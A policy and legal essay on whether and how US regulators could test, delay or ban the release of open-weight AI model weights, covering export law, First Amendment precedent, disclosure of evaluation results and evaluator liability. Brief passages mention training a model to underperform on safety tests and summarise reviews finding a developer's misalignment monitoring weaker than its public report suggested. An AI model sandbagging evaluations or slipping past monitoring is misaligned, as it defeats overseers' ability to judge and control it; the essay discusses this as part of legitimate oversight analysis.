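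Models that undergo the same tests can still face different consequences. If trained-in refusals are enough to clear a model for hosted access but not for publication, Anthropic can sell its model while an equally capable open-weight competitor waits. That gives Anthropic a commercial advantage, although the difference in risk may well justify it. Lawmakers can limit the danger of regulatory capture by keeping developers out of decisions on particular models and having the regulator set the threshold in public. Sacks's objection is a good reason for these precautions, but it does not show that a dangerous model is safe to publish.

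### Outcomes between publishing and withholding

A finding need not lead to a simple yes or no. *Beyond the Binary* recommends full openness for most models and a set of restricted channels for those that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. A regulator could choose among four:

- Hosted access only: the developer sells the model as a service, with its safeguards in place.
- Sandboxes: researchers experiment on the model in a controlled environment, without getting the raw weights.
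- Vetted recipients: the developer sends the weights only to people whose identity and security it has checked. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank share sensitive records in this way.
- Delayed weights: the developer offers hosted access now, and publishes the weights on a later date.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would allow all of these, because the Secretary could restrict a model's release to particular people or channels, or make it depend on specified safeguards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, which was an informal version of such a restriction.

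Vetted recipients are the riskiest of the four. Each one holds a full copy that could leak, as Meta's LLaMA did. If 100 laboratories each have a 1% chance of leaking the weights, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

This may be acceptable for a model that only just exceeded the limit. For one that can help make a pathogen, a sandbox is much safer, though it costs more to run and researchers can do less in it than with their own copy.

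The right outcome also depends on the type of danger. A delay helps against hacking because defenders can use the time. If Larch-2 can break into networks, its developer can give security teams hosted access for three months so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers get the model. Some flaws will remain because many organisations are slow to update their software, but the model will be less useful to attackers after the delay.

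Biological risks may call for more than a delay. Amodei worries that a capable model could let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while preparing a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a 90-day delay would only postpone the danger by 90 days. An adverse finding on biological weapons should therefore forbid release of the weights, with hosted access allowed only if the company's safeguards are good enough.

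### Deadlines, proof and appeals

Procedural rules can matter as much as the choice of legal effect, because a ban on release protects very little if it ends whenever an evaluator is late. The table gives one workable set of rules for each effect.

| | Advisory | Delay | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator misses its deadline | One short extension, then the developer may publish | One extension of 30 days, then the developer may publish unless the regulator orders a delay and gives reasons | Hosted access only, and the developer can ask a court to set a final date |
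| Burden of proof | The evaluator explains its evidence | The regulator shows that a second team reproduced the dangerous result | The regulator shows the same for the original model, and the developer then shows that its changes worked |
| Appeal | The developer can correct factual errors | Fast hearing before someone outside the agency | The same hearing, followed by court review within weeks |
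| Expiry | None needed | A fixed date, such as 90 days | A new finding, with a retest at least every six months |
| Penalty | For publishing untested or concealing the finding | Also for publishing early | A share of revenue, and criminal liability for wilful violations |

Only delays on the government's side should count toward an extension. A developer that hands over the weights three weeks late has used up its own time, and the evaluation period should not start until the evaluator has everything it needs. Otherwise a developer could submit its files slowly and wait for the deadline to pass.

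The burden of proof can shift from the regulator to the developer because they know different things. The regulator has the adverse result, so it should have to defend that result. After two months of retraining, the developer knows what it changed, so it should have to show that the danger is gone. It cannot prove this with certainty, but it can submit the new model to the same attacks and meet the same statistical standard as any other candidate.

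A prohibition also needs regular retests, because an equally capable model may become freely available in the meantime. Keeping Larch-2 off the internet would then prevent little harm, and the regulator should have to consider that even if the developer has changed nothing. With scheduled retests, unlike under the FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit, a prohibition does not lapse just because an official forgot to renew an order. However, a slow or hostile regulator could keep a harmless model off the market for longer, so the developer needs quick access to a court.

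Daily fines work badly for the release of weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day that a violation continues counts as a separate violation, but it is unclear how long the violation lasts when a developer uploads weights. A developer could publish the weights, delete its own copy the next morning and argue that it owes $10 million for a single day, even though thousands of people already have the file. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue. A large one-off penalty for the upload itself, in proportion to revenue as Anthropic proposes, would deter such a company better.

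### How developers would respond

Stricter consequences give a developer more reason to avoid the test. An advisory finding causes it some embarrassment and perhaps weakens its position in later court cases. A prohibition can block the release entirely, so a developer that expects one has good reason to keep a model just below the threshold for testing, or to train it to perform below its ability on the tests.

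AI developers would find it harder to skip the test than the factories in Gujarat found it to skip their audits, which many never filed. Publishing weights is a public act, and a regulator can search the main sharing sites for uncleared models. An employee could still leak the weights anonymously, and the company could deny involvement. The regulator could compare the leaked file's fingerprint with that of the submitted file, but a match would show only where the file came from. A prohibition should therefore come with the security requirements that would apply to any valuable hosted model.

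Graded outcomes reduce the temptation to cheat on the evaluation, because a developer that can still earn money from Larch-2 through hosted access would not lose its entire investment. This helps Meta or OpenAI more than a university, which may have no hosted service and no wish to run one.

An American company would gain little by uploading its weights from an office abroad, since the FRONTIER Act's orders bind affiliates wherever they are. A foreign competitor that never submits its model is a more serious problem. If a Chinese laboratory is likely to publish something as capable as Larch-2 within a few months, a long American prohibition would prevent only a few months of harm and drive users to the foreign model. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, because that is in its own interest.

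Until there is such an agreement, delay seems the best default for an adverse finding about hacking. It gives defenders time when they can use it, holds up the developer for a few months at most, and gives developers less reason to evade the test than a ban would. A ban is easier to justify for findings about weapons, and for a model that goes well beyond anything people can already download. Advisory findings suit models close to the limit, where the evaluator cannot tell whether the extra risk is real.

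## Could a US agency lawfully stop someone publishing weights?

A US agency could lawfully delay or ban a release only if Congress had given it the power to do so and using that power did not violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Under existing law, the Commerce Department has a disputed power over some releases, and no agency has a general power to require clearance before release. No court has decided whether publishing a model's weights counts as speech.

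### What export law covers

The most likely source of this power is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has long treated making software available for download outside the country as an export. Uploading a file in California can therefore count as exporting it.

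The rules exempt published software and technology, meaning anything made available to the public without limits on redistribution. BIS therefore has little authority over weights that are already online. Gomes writes that every open-weight model qualifies for the exemption automatically. That may be slightly too strong, because some licences limit how users can pass the weights on.

It is less clear whether the exemption protects the first upload. Before release, the weights are a private file, and BIS can regulate the export of private files. It could write to the developer that exporting the weights requires a licence, as it did with the Fable 5 directive. The developer could answer that uploading the weights publishes them and so exempts them from the rules. BIS could reply that this would let anyone avoid a licence requirement by publishing the file without a licence.

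BIS has settled such a conflict before by rewriting the exemption. Since 2020, certain files for 3D-printing guns have stayed under export control even after someone posts them online. BIS could try the same with weights, but it would then have to defend a rule that directly targets publication.

The main legal doubt about the Fable 5 directive would not help a developer who publishes weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a company "releases" its technology by letting a foreigner send prompts to a hosted model, but accepts that giving someone the weights probably is a release. A broader doubt is whether the Commerce Department can treat an AI model as an item under export rules at all, a step the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls novel.

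The government has tried once to put model weights on the list of controlled items, and that rule excluded open models. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a category for the weights of certain advanced closed models, and Gomes quotes a provision that excluded any published model. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. To stop an open release today, BIS would have to write to the developer individually or make a new rule.

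BIS would have some advantages if the developer sued. Cremean (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, finds that courts tend to uphold agencies' export decisions, and Congress exempted these decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge an agency. A developer could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Even if the power were undisputed, it would have practical limits. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. For an American developer, the last chokepoint is just before the upload. A Chinese laboratory can upload from China, so BIS has to restrict something the laboratory needs from abroad. The November rule restricts access to chips by requiring licences for overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing to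 Chinese companies. That may slow the training of the next model, but it does not involve testing whether any model is dangerous.

### Why an executive order is not enough

A president cannot, by executive order alone, require every developer to get clearance before publishing weights, or create fines for those who don't. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president can tell agencies to test models that companies volunteer, as Executive Order 14409 does, or to use powers they already have.

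President Biden's 2023 order on AI probably came close to the limit of what an agency can require under existing law. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results, relying on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. That power might support part of a testing mandate, but forbidding publication would go far beyond collecting information. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

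Emergency sanctions powers let a president block dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that limit to block a government ban on new TikTok downloads. Legion Legaltech, which sued over the Fable 5 directive on June 23, 2026, argued that the limit also protects Fable, according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay. The government lifted the directive a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

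A general duty to obtain clearance therefore needs a new statute, and courts would then have to decide whether it restricts speech.

### Why courts distrust bans in advance

A prior restraint forbids publication in advance, instead of punishing the publisher afterwards. English law once required printers to get a licence, and according to Open Casebook's introduction to the subject, one of the First Amendment's original purposes was to prevent such restraints in America. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges close "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers.

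Unlike a prosecutor, who has to prove a case in court, a censor can just withhold permission. The public never sees what the censor stopped, so it can't judge whether the decision was right. Officials whose job is to look for danger also have little reason to approve anything doubtful. But the presumption against prior restraint has exceptions. The *Near* court accepted that a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

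Punishing the publisher after weights are released works poorly, because it cannot retrieve them. A federal judge faced a similar problem in 1979 and barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The judge thought that wrongly allowing publication might be irreversible. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A judge may therefore be willing to stop an irreversible release, but the order does little good if someone else is about to publish the same thing.

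### The encryption cases

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government used export rules to restrict encryption software. Programmers write source code in a language people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, the ones and zeros it runs.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department refused permission for both, as Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Bernstein sued and won. In 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the source code was speech because cryptographers use it to express ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressly left open whether object code was also speech. It also faulted the licensing system,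 which gave officials wide discretion without firm deadlines or proper court review.

The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the original panel's opinion, so that opinion is not binding. The government relaxed its encryption rules, and the dispute ended without a ruling from the larger panel.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course, but US export rules restricted this. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. That holding still stands, but the court did not decide whether the export rules were unconstitutional. The government had changed the rules, so the court sent the case back to the lower court.

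In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was partly protected speech. It still upheld an order against posting the program online, because the order targeted what the program did.

Later litigation over 3D-printed guns shows how hard it is to get such an order in time. Blackman (2020), a lawyer for the side that wanted to post the files, describes arguing against four requests for emergency orders in five days. The first three courts refused to stop the posting. The fourth blocked it worldwide, but the files had already been online.

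### Are weights more like a book or a machine?

*Bernstein* and *Junger* rested on source code being readable. Rozenshtein argues that weights are different, since even an expert can't understand billions of numbers by reading them, and people share weights mainly so that computers can run them. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that nobody writes the weights, and that developers design a model to produce text on almost anything, including opinions they don't share. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also conclude that sharing weights is conduct.

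*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) replies that the numbers on a music CD are also unreadable until a machine decodes them. The developer chooses which texts to train on and how much emphasis to give each, much as an editor compiles an anthology, and the Supreme Court protects editorial choices even when an algorithm carries them out. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's.

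Paradis also separates publishing a model from running it. The software that runs a model is a set of instructions, which the government can regulate fairly freely. The weights are data about human speech, so restricting their publication should be much harder. On this view, Congress could punish someone for attacking a network with Larch-2 and perhaps restrict the software that runs the attack, but would need a very strong reason to stop the developer from posting the weights.

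The functional argument seems stronger for a law about hacking. A CD reproduces the song the musician recorded, but a model that breaks into a network carries out an attack its developer may never have imagined. Still, Rozenshtein probably goes too far in treating weights as useless for communication between people. Safety researchers use software to study weights directly, and publishing them lets other laboratories check the findings. Rozenshtein accepts two exceptions, one where a restriction might interfere with users' own right to use a model and another where someone publishes weights as a protest.

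Blocking a model's release is harder for the government to defend when the concern is biology rather than hacking. A regulator that blocks a model because it explains how to make a pathogen is objecting to information, which looks more like censorship than objecting to a working cyberattack does. Salib and colleagues would answer that courts have long allowed limits on speech that helps people commit crimes. But courts may examine most closely the findings that best justify a ban on safety grounds.

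The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) and the Abundance Institute, in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), both support open models and told the government that the First Amendment limits its power to restrict them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. That is good advice for Congress, which would have to write the statute before knowing how courts will rule.

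Two pending cases may not settle this question soon, because neither is about publishing weights. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) discusses an appeal over a Minnesota law on AI-made nude images. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida asked a court in September to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails.

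### Testing, waiting and banning

If weights are not speech, a law restricting them needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. If publishing them mixes speech with conduct, courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to burden speech no more than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, which Paradis favours, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

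The table gives predictions, since no court has applied any of these standards to a mandate for testing weights.

| | Weights are not speech | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to submit the model for testing | Lawful | Very likely lawful | Probably lawful if it covers only models that a screening test flags |
| 30-day wait | Lawful | Probably lawful if the end date is firm | Uncertain, because the government must show that a shorter wait would not do |
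| Ban after an adverse finding | Lawful if the finding has a rational basis | Probably lawful if release would add a serious danger | Hard to defend, except perhaps with strong evidence about weapons |

A duty to submit a model for evaluation is the legally safest option because the developer can still publish. Requiring the developer to write reports as well may raise a separate question, since the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test case for such requirements.

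The Supreme Court's 2025 TikTok decision helps the government. The court assumed that a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or close it in the United States affected speech, but upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. That standard applied because Congress's concern about China collecting users' data did not depend on what anyone said on TikTok. Concern about a model's ability to attack networks is similar. But TikTok's users could still post the same videos elsewhere, while a developer barred from publishing weights has no equivalent outlet, since hosted access does not give researchers the weights.

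Evidence of marginal risk would matter under either kind of scrutiny, because it is hard to justify burdening speech with a ban that prevents little harm. If an evaluator reported only an absolute score, the government's lawyers would lack that evidence.

Blocking foreign models on American platforms would not avoid the First Amendment either. A Beijing laboratory may have no rights under it, but Hugging Face and its American users do. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

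### What film censorship adds

Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a state board before showing it. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, deliberately showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the review system lacked three safeguards:

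- The censor must decide within a short, fixed time.
- A court must then rule promptly.
- The censor must go to court to justify a ban, and prove its case there.

A developer might follow Freedman's example by publishing a harmless model without the required evaluation and then challenging the whole law. Congress could reduce that risk by writing all three safeguards into the law.

A deadline suits a testing law if it leaves enough time for the evaluation. A censorship board can watch a film in an afternoon, but an evaluator needs weeks to fine-tune a large model, so 30 days is easier to defend for weights than for a film. If the evaluator runs late, the regulator should have to ask a judge for a short extension rather than prolong the wait on its own authority.

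In a 1971 case about customs seizures of obscene material, the Supreme Court allowed 14 days for the government to go to court and 60 more for the court to rule. Adding those limits to a 30-day test gives:

30 + 14 + 60 = 104 days

That is longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag behind the best proprietary models. A statute should set shorter deadlines, perhaps five days to file and 30 for a ruling. The judge would also need security clearance procedures and an independent technical expert, because the government could not describe a biological attack in open court.

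Current proposals would need to change most on the burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has to sue to challenge an emergency order, whereas *Freedman* would require the regulator to file the case. By the same principle, if a developer retrains its model after an adverse finding, a law could require the developer to submit evidence that the changes worked, but the regulator should still have to persuade the court that the new version is dangerous.

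Courts might not require all of the *Freedman* safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for events in parks did not need them, because officials did not judge what anyone planned to say. It still required clear standards and access to a court. This more lenient rule may cover a test of whether a model can break into a network, but a test of what a model can explain about viruses is closer to reviewing a film before its release. A single statute covering both tests would therefore be safer with the full *Freedman* procedure.

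## Should the results be published?

A judge reviewing a ban would see the evidence behind it, in a closed hearing if necessary. The law must also specify what everyone else may see, including competitors, businesses that might use the model and people who might misuse it. People calling for transparency often group together six things that a regulator could publish separately.

| What the regulator could publish | Who gains | What could go wrong |
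|---|---|---|
| The rule and its thresholds | Developers can plan, and outsiders can check that the regulator treats companies alike | A developer may train a model to score just under the limit |
| The fact that a test took place | Users learn which models skipped it | Rivals learn about unannounced products |
| The verdict | Users and hosting platforms can choose between models | People may mistake a pass for a guarantee, and a fail tells thieves which weights to steal |
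| The scores | Researchers can compare models, and defenders know what to prepare for | Attackers learn which model is best at what |
| The methods | Other labs can find errors and repeat the test | Developers can train on the questions, and attackers can copy the fine-tuning |
| The harmful outputs | A few specialists can check the scoring | A working exploit is dangerous whichever model wrote it |

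Thresholds should nearly always be public, and harmful outputs should almost never be. An exam board publishes its syllabus and pass mark but keeps the questions secret, and a regulator could do the same. It might announce that a model fails if it completes a certain kind of network attack in more than one run in ten, without revealing the simulated networks used in the test.

The regulator should eventually disclose that a test took place, even if the developer withdrew the model. If developers can quietly withdraw models after seeing a bad draft report, the public will hear only about the models that passed.

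The case for secrecy is strongest for tests related to weapons. Test questions about nerve agents could reveal which steps government chemists think are hardest. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold results for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can see its size and design, though usually not how the developer trained it.

Disclosure can also discourage developers from looking for problems. PulseAugur summarises a METR note that acknowledges this danger and suggests sharing some information only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. A mandate reduces the danger because an outside evaluator will look for problems even if the developer does not.

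### What CAISI published about DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its results on May 1. About a month later, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing such reports. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on their questions.

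CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance of solving the task. CAISI then put ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

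By this measure V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only two months old. The two sets of figures differ largely because of the choice of tests. V4 Pro did nearly as well as the American models on several well-known benchmarks, but much worse on three that DeepSeek had not reported:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
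|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software engineering, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

This shows how publication can help users, who would otherwise have had only the results of benchmarks the developer chose. CAISI took some care to be fair. It chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to make sure it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

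The eight-month figure is a poor measure of danger, however. Each of the five subjects counted equally, so hacking made up a fifth of the total, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks. Outsiders can see these weaknesses because CAISI described its method. But they can't repeat the two non-public tests, which gave two of V4 Pro's three worst results relative to its rivals, so a sceptic in Beijing has to take those results on trust. It would help to give UK AISI the same secret questions so that it could check the results.

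CAISI published nothing about V4 Pro's safeguards, its knowledge of weapons or the effect of fine-tuning. NIST's earlier report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered security and rated DeepSeek's models behind American ones. Readers of the V4 Pro report cannot tell whether CAISI skipped such tests or withheld the results. A mandated evaluator should list every risk it tested, even where it withholds the result.

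### Rules that only some companies have read

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported in August that the administration would share the details of its framework for reviewing hosted models before release only with participating companies. Semafor reported that officials nevertheless told companies they planned a public event to promote the framework.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the framework rested on. The group sued on September 1. A first batch of 132 pages arrived by mid-September but revealed very little, according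 to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement. The government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter of October 30, in which officials withheld all 60 pages they had found:

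- the framework itself, seven pages dated July 31
- a seven-page draft executive order, which the government identified as the record on legal authority
- 28 messages, totalling 46 pages, that told AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model

The government cited national security, confidential business information and the privacy of internal deliberations, among other grounds. No court appears to have ruled on these claims yet.

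Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. The partner names came from companies' confidential customer lists, and publishing the classified hacking benchmark would ruin it. But officials have already gone over the seven-page framework with several companies, so it is much harder to believe that none of it is safe to release.

People who disagree about most AI regulation object to the secrecy. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argues that secrecy violates the rule of law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stronger oversight, compares AI testing to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones. A secret mandate would put small open-weight developers at the same disadvantage.

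Outsiders can check even a benchmark that has to stay classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure sites and take no money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

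### What embedded evaluators may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given outside evaluators more access to confidential information, under contracts that limit what the evaluators can publish. These contracts mostly cover hosted models, but a mandate for open-weight models would have to resolve the same conflicts between evaluators' access and their freedom to publish.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal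 AI Tools* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication as well as to redact confidential information. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms:

- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing and must approve the staff.
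- Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete report.
- Transluce can disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

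OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors but fell short of the promise.

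The restriction on internal models would be a serious flaw in a mandate to evaluate open-weight models before release, because every model is still internal when the evaluator tests it. If the developer then shelved the model because of an adverse finding, the evaluator could never publish that finding.

The right to disclose the effect of restrictions is worth copying. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to its four-month pilot. Such disclosure lets readers know how much to discount a conclusion without seeing the secret evidence.

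### When the public version looks safer

Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrate how much withheld evidence can matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, for METR in October, before the new access terms applied. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

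The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but they thought this was mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have accepted the right conclusion for partly the wrong reason, and would then have been too confident about the next, more capable model.

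A public clearance should give the reason for the verdict as well as the verdict itself. The reason matters even more for open weights, because people may remove a model's trained-in refusals after release.

METR had much deeper access for its November work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the public saw less of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

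*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report on how much AI has sped up its research. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

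The public statement was probably accurate, but it hid how close the number was. That matters because METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the limit were 40%, a clearance that gave only "below the limit" would not distinguish a model that scored 10% from one that scored 39%. The evaluator should publish the score with its margin of error unless publishing the number would itself be dangerous.

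### Who can check a result

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can check much of the evaluator's work. A university can download the model, repeat any public test and try attacks that the evaluator didn't think of. It needs to know the evaluator's settings, though, because they can change the result. CAISI's scores on one popular programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it gives models different instructions, tools and amounts of computing power.

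Outsiders cannot check an adverse finding about a model that stays unreleased. The developer has an obvious reason to dispute the finding, and the regulator has one to defend it. The public's main protection against a mistaken or politically motivated ban is therefore the second team, which tries to reproduce the dangerous result. The regulator should name that team and publish whether it succeeded.

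Publishing results can also help attackers. If an evaluator reports that a downloadable model is unusually good at attacking power stations, attackers will know which one to get. They might well discover this soon after release anyway, so secrecy would give defenders only a little more time. If the regulator blocks the model, attackers can't download it, so the regulator can be fairly open about what the model can do. In either case, it should keep the fine-tuning data and methods secret, because they may work on other open-weight models.

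### A public summary and a confidential annex

A law could divide each evaluation into a public summary and a confidential annex. The summary would contain:

- the verdict, the threshold and the reason for the result
- every risk the evaluator tested, and how large an attack budget it used
- the scores with their margins of error, or broad ranges for weapons
- a statement of what is missing, and whether the conclusions depend on it

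The annex would hold the test questions, the fine-tuning data, the harmful outputs and any trade secrets. The regulator, the rechecking team and any court hearing an appeal would see all of it, subject to security clearance. Congress could give a few cleared staff the same access, so that the deciding agency would not be the only part of government able to examine its own decisions.

The summary for a cleared model should appear no later than the weights. For an adverse finding, the regulator could allow 30 days before publication for factual corrections and the second team's check. If the finding is only advisory, the developer should have to wait for the summary before releasing the weights, because the finding's force comes mostly from public attention.

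The regulator should decide what to redact, after hearing from the developer and the evaluator. Each redaction should have an end date that fits the reason for it. Facts that anyone can read from the download could become public on release day. Details of a software flaw could become public once the software's maker has fixed it, or after 90 days. Training methods could stay secret for a year, with an extension only if the developer can justify one. A year is generous, because rivals will probably have reached the same result on their own by then. Weapons information is the exception and should have no automatic end date, but someone other than the official who withheld it should review the decision every two years.

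Congress would have to write these duties and dates into the statute. If it left publication to the Freedom of Information Act, the regulator could answer requests as the White House did in October, by claiming an exemption for every page.

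## Who is liable if a cleared model is later used to cause harm?

A published summary of an evaluation helps people decide whether to trust a model, but if someone later uses the model to cause harm, the summary also shows the victims' lawyers what the evaluator tested and what it left out. No court appears to have decided whether an AI evaluator is liable for such harm, so the best guide is how courts have treated inspectors of aircraft, vaccines, breast implants and ships.

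### Suing the lab

Suppose an accredited lab clears the retrained Larch-2, and the developer publishes the weights. Four months later a criminal fine-tunes the model on cyberattack material and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. Two patients die because ambulances have to go elsewhere, and the hospital loses $30 million. The police never identify the criminal, so the patients' families and the hospital sue the lab.

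Under ordinary US negligence law, which varies somewhat between states, they would have to establish four things:

1. Duty of care: the lab owed them reasonable care, although they had no contract with it. Many US courts accept that someone who takes on a service can owe this duty to outsiders if the service is plainly needed to protect them. The outsiders usually have to show that the carelessness increased their risk, that the service fulfilled a duty the client owed them, or that someone relied on it. A lab whose verdict decides whether weights come out fits this rule fairly well.
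2. Breach: the lab was careless. Being wrong is not enough. If it tried every attack that a competent lab would have tried, and the criminal found a cleverer one, there was probably no breach.
3. Causation: the carelessness led to the harm. A stranger's crime often breaks the chain, but usually not when that kind of crime is the danger the defendant was supposed to guard against. A security firm that leaves the gate open can't simply blame the burglar.
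4. Damages: the law compensates this kind of loss. The families could claim for the deaths. The hospital might recover little, because courts generally don't make a careless stranger pay for purely financial losses.

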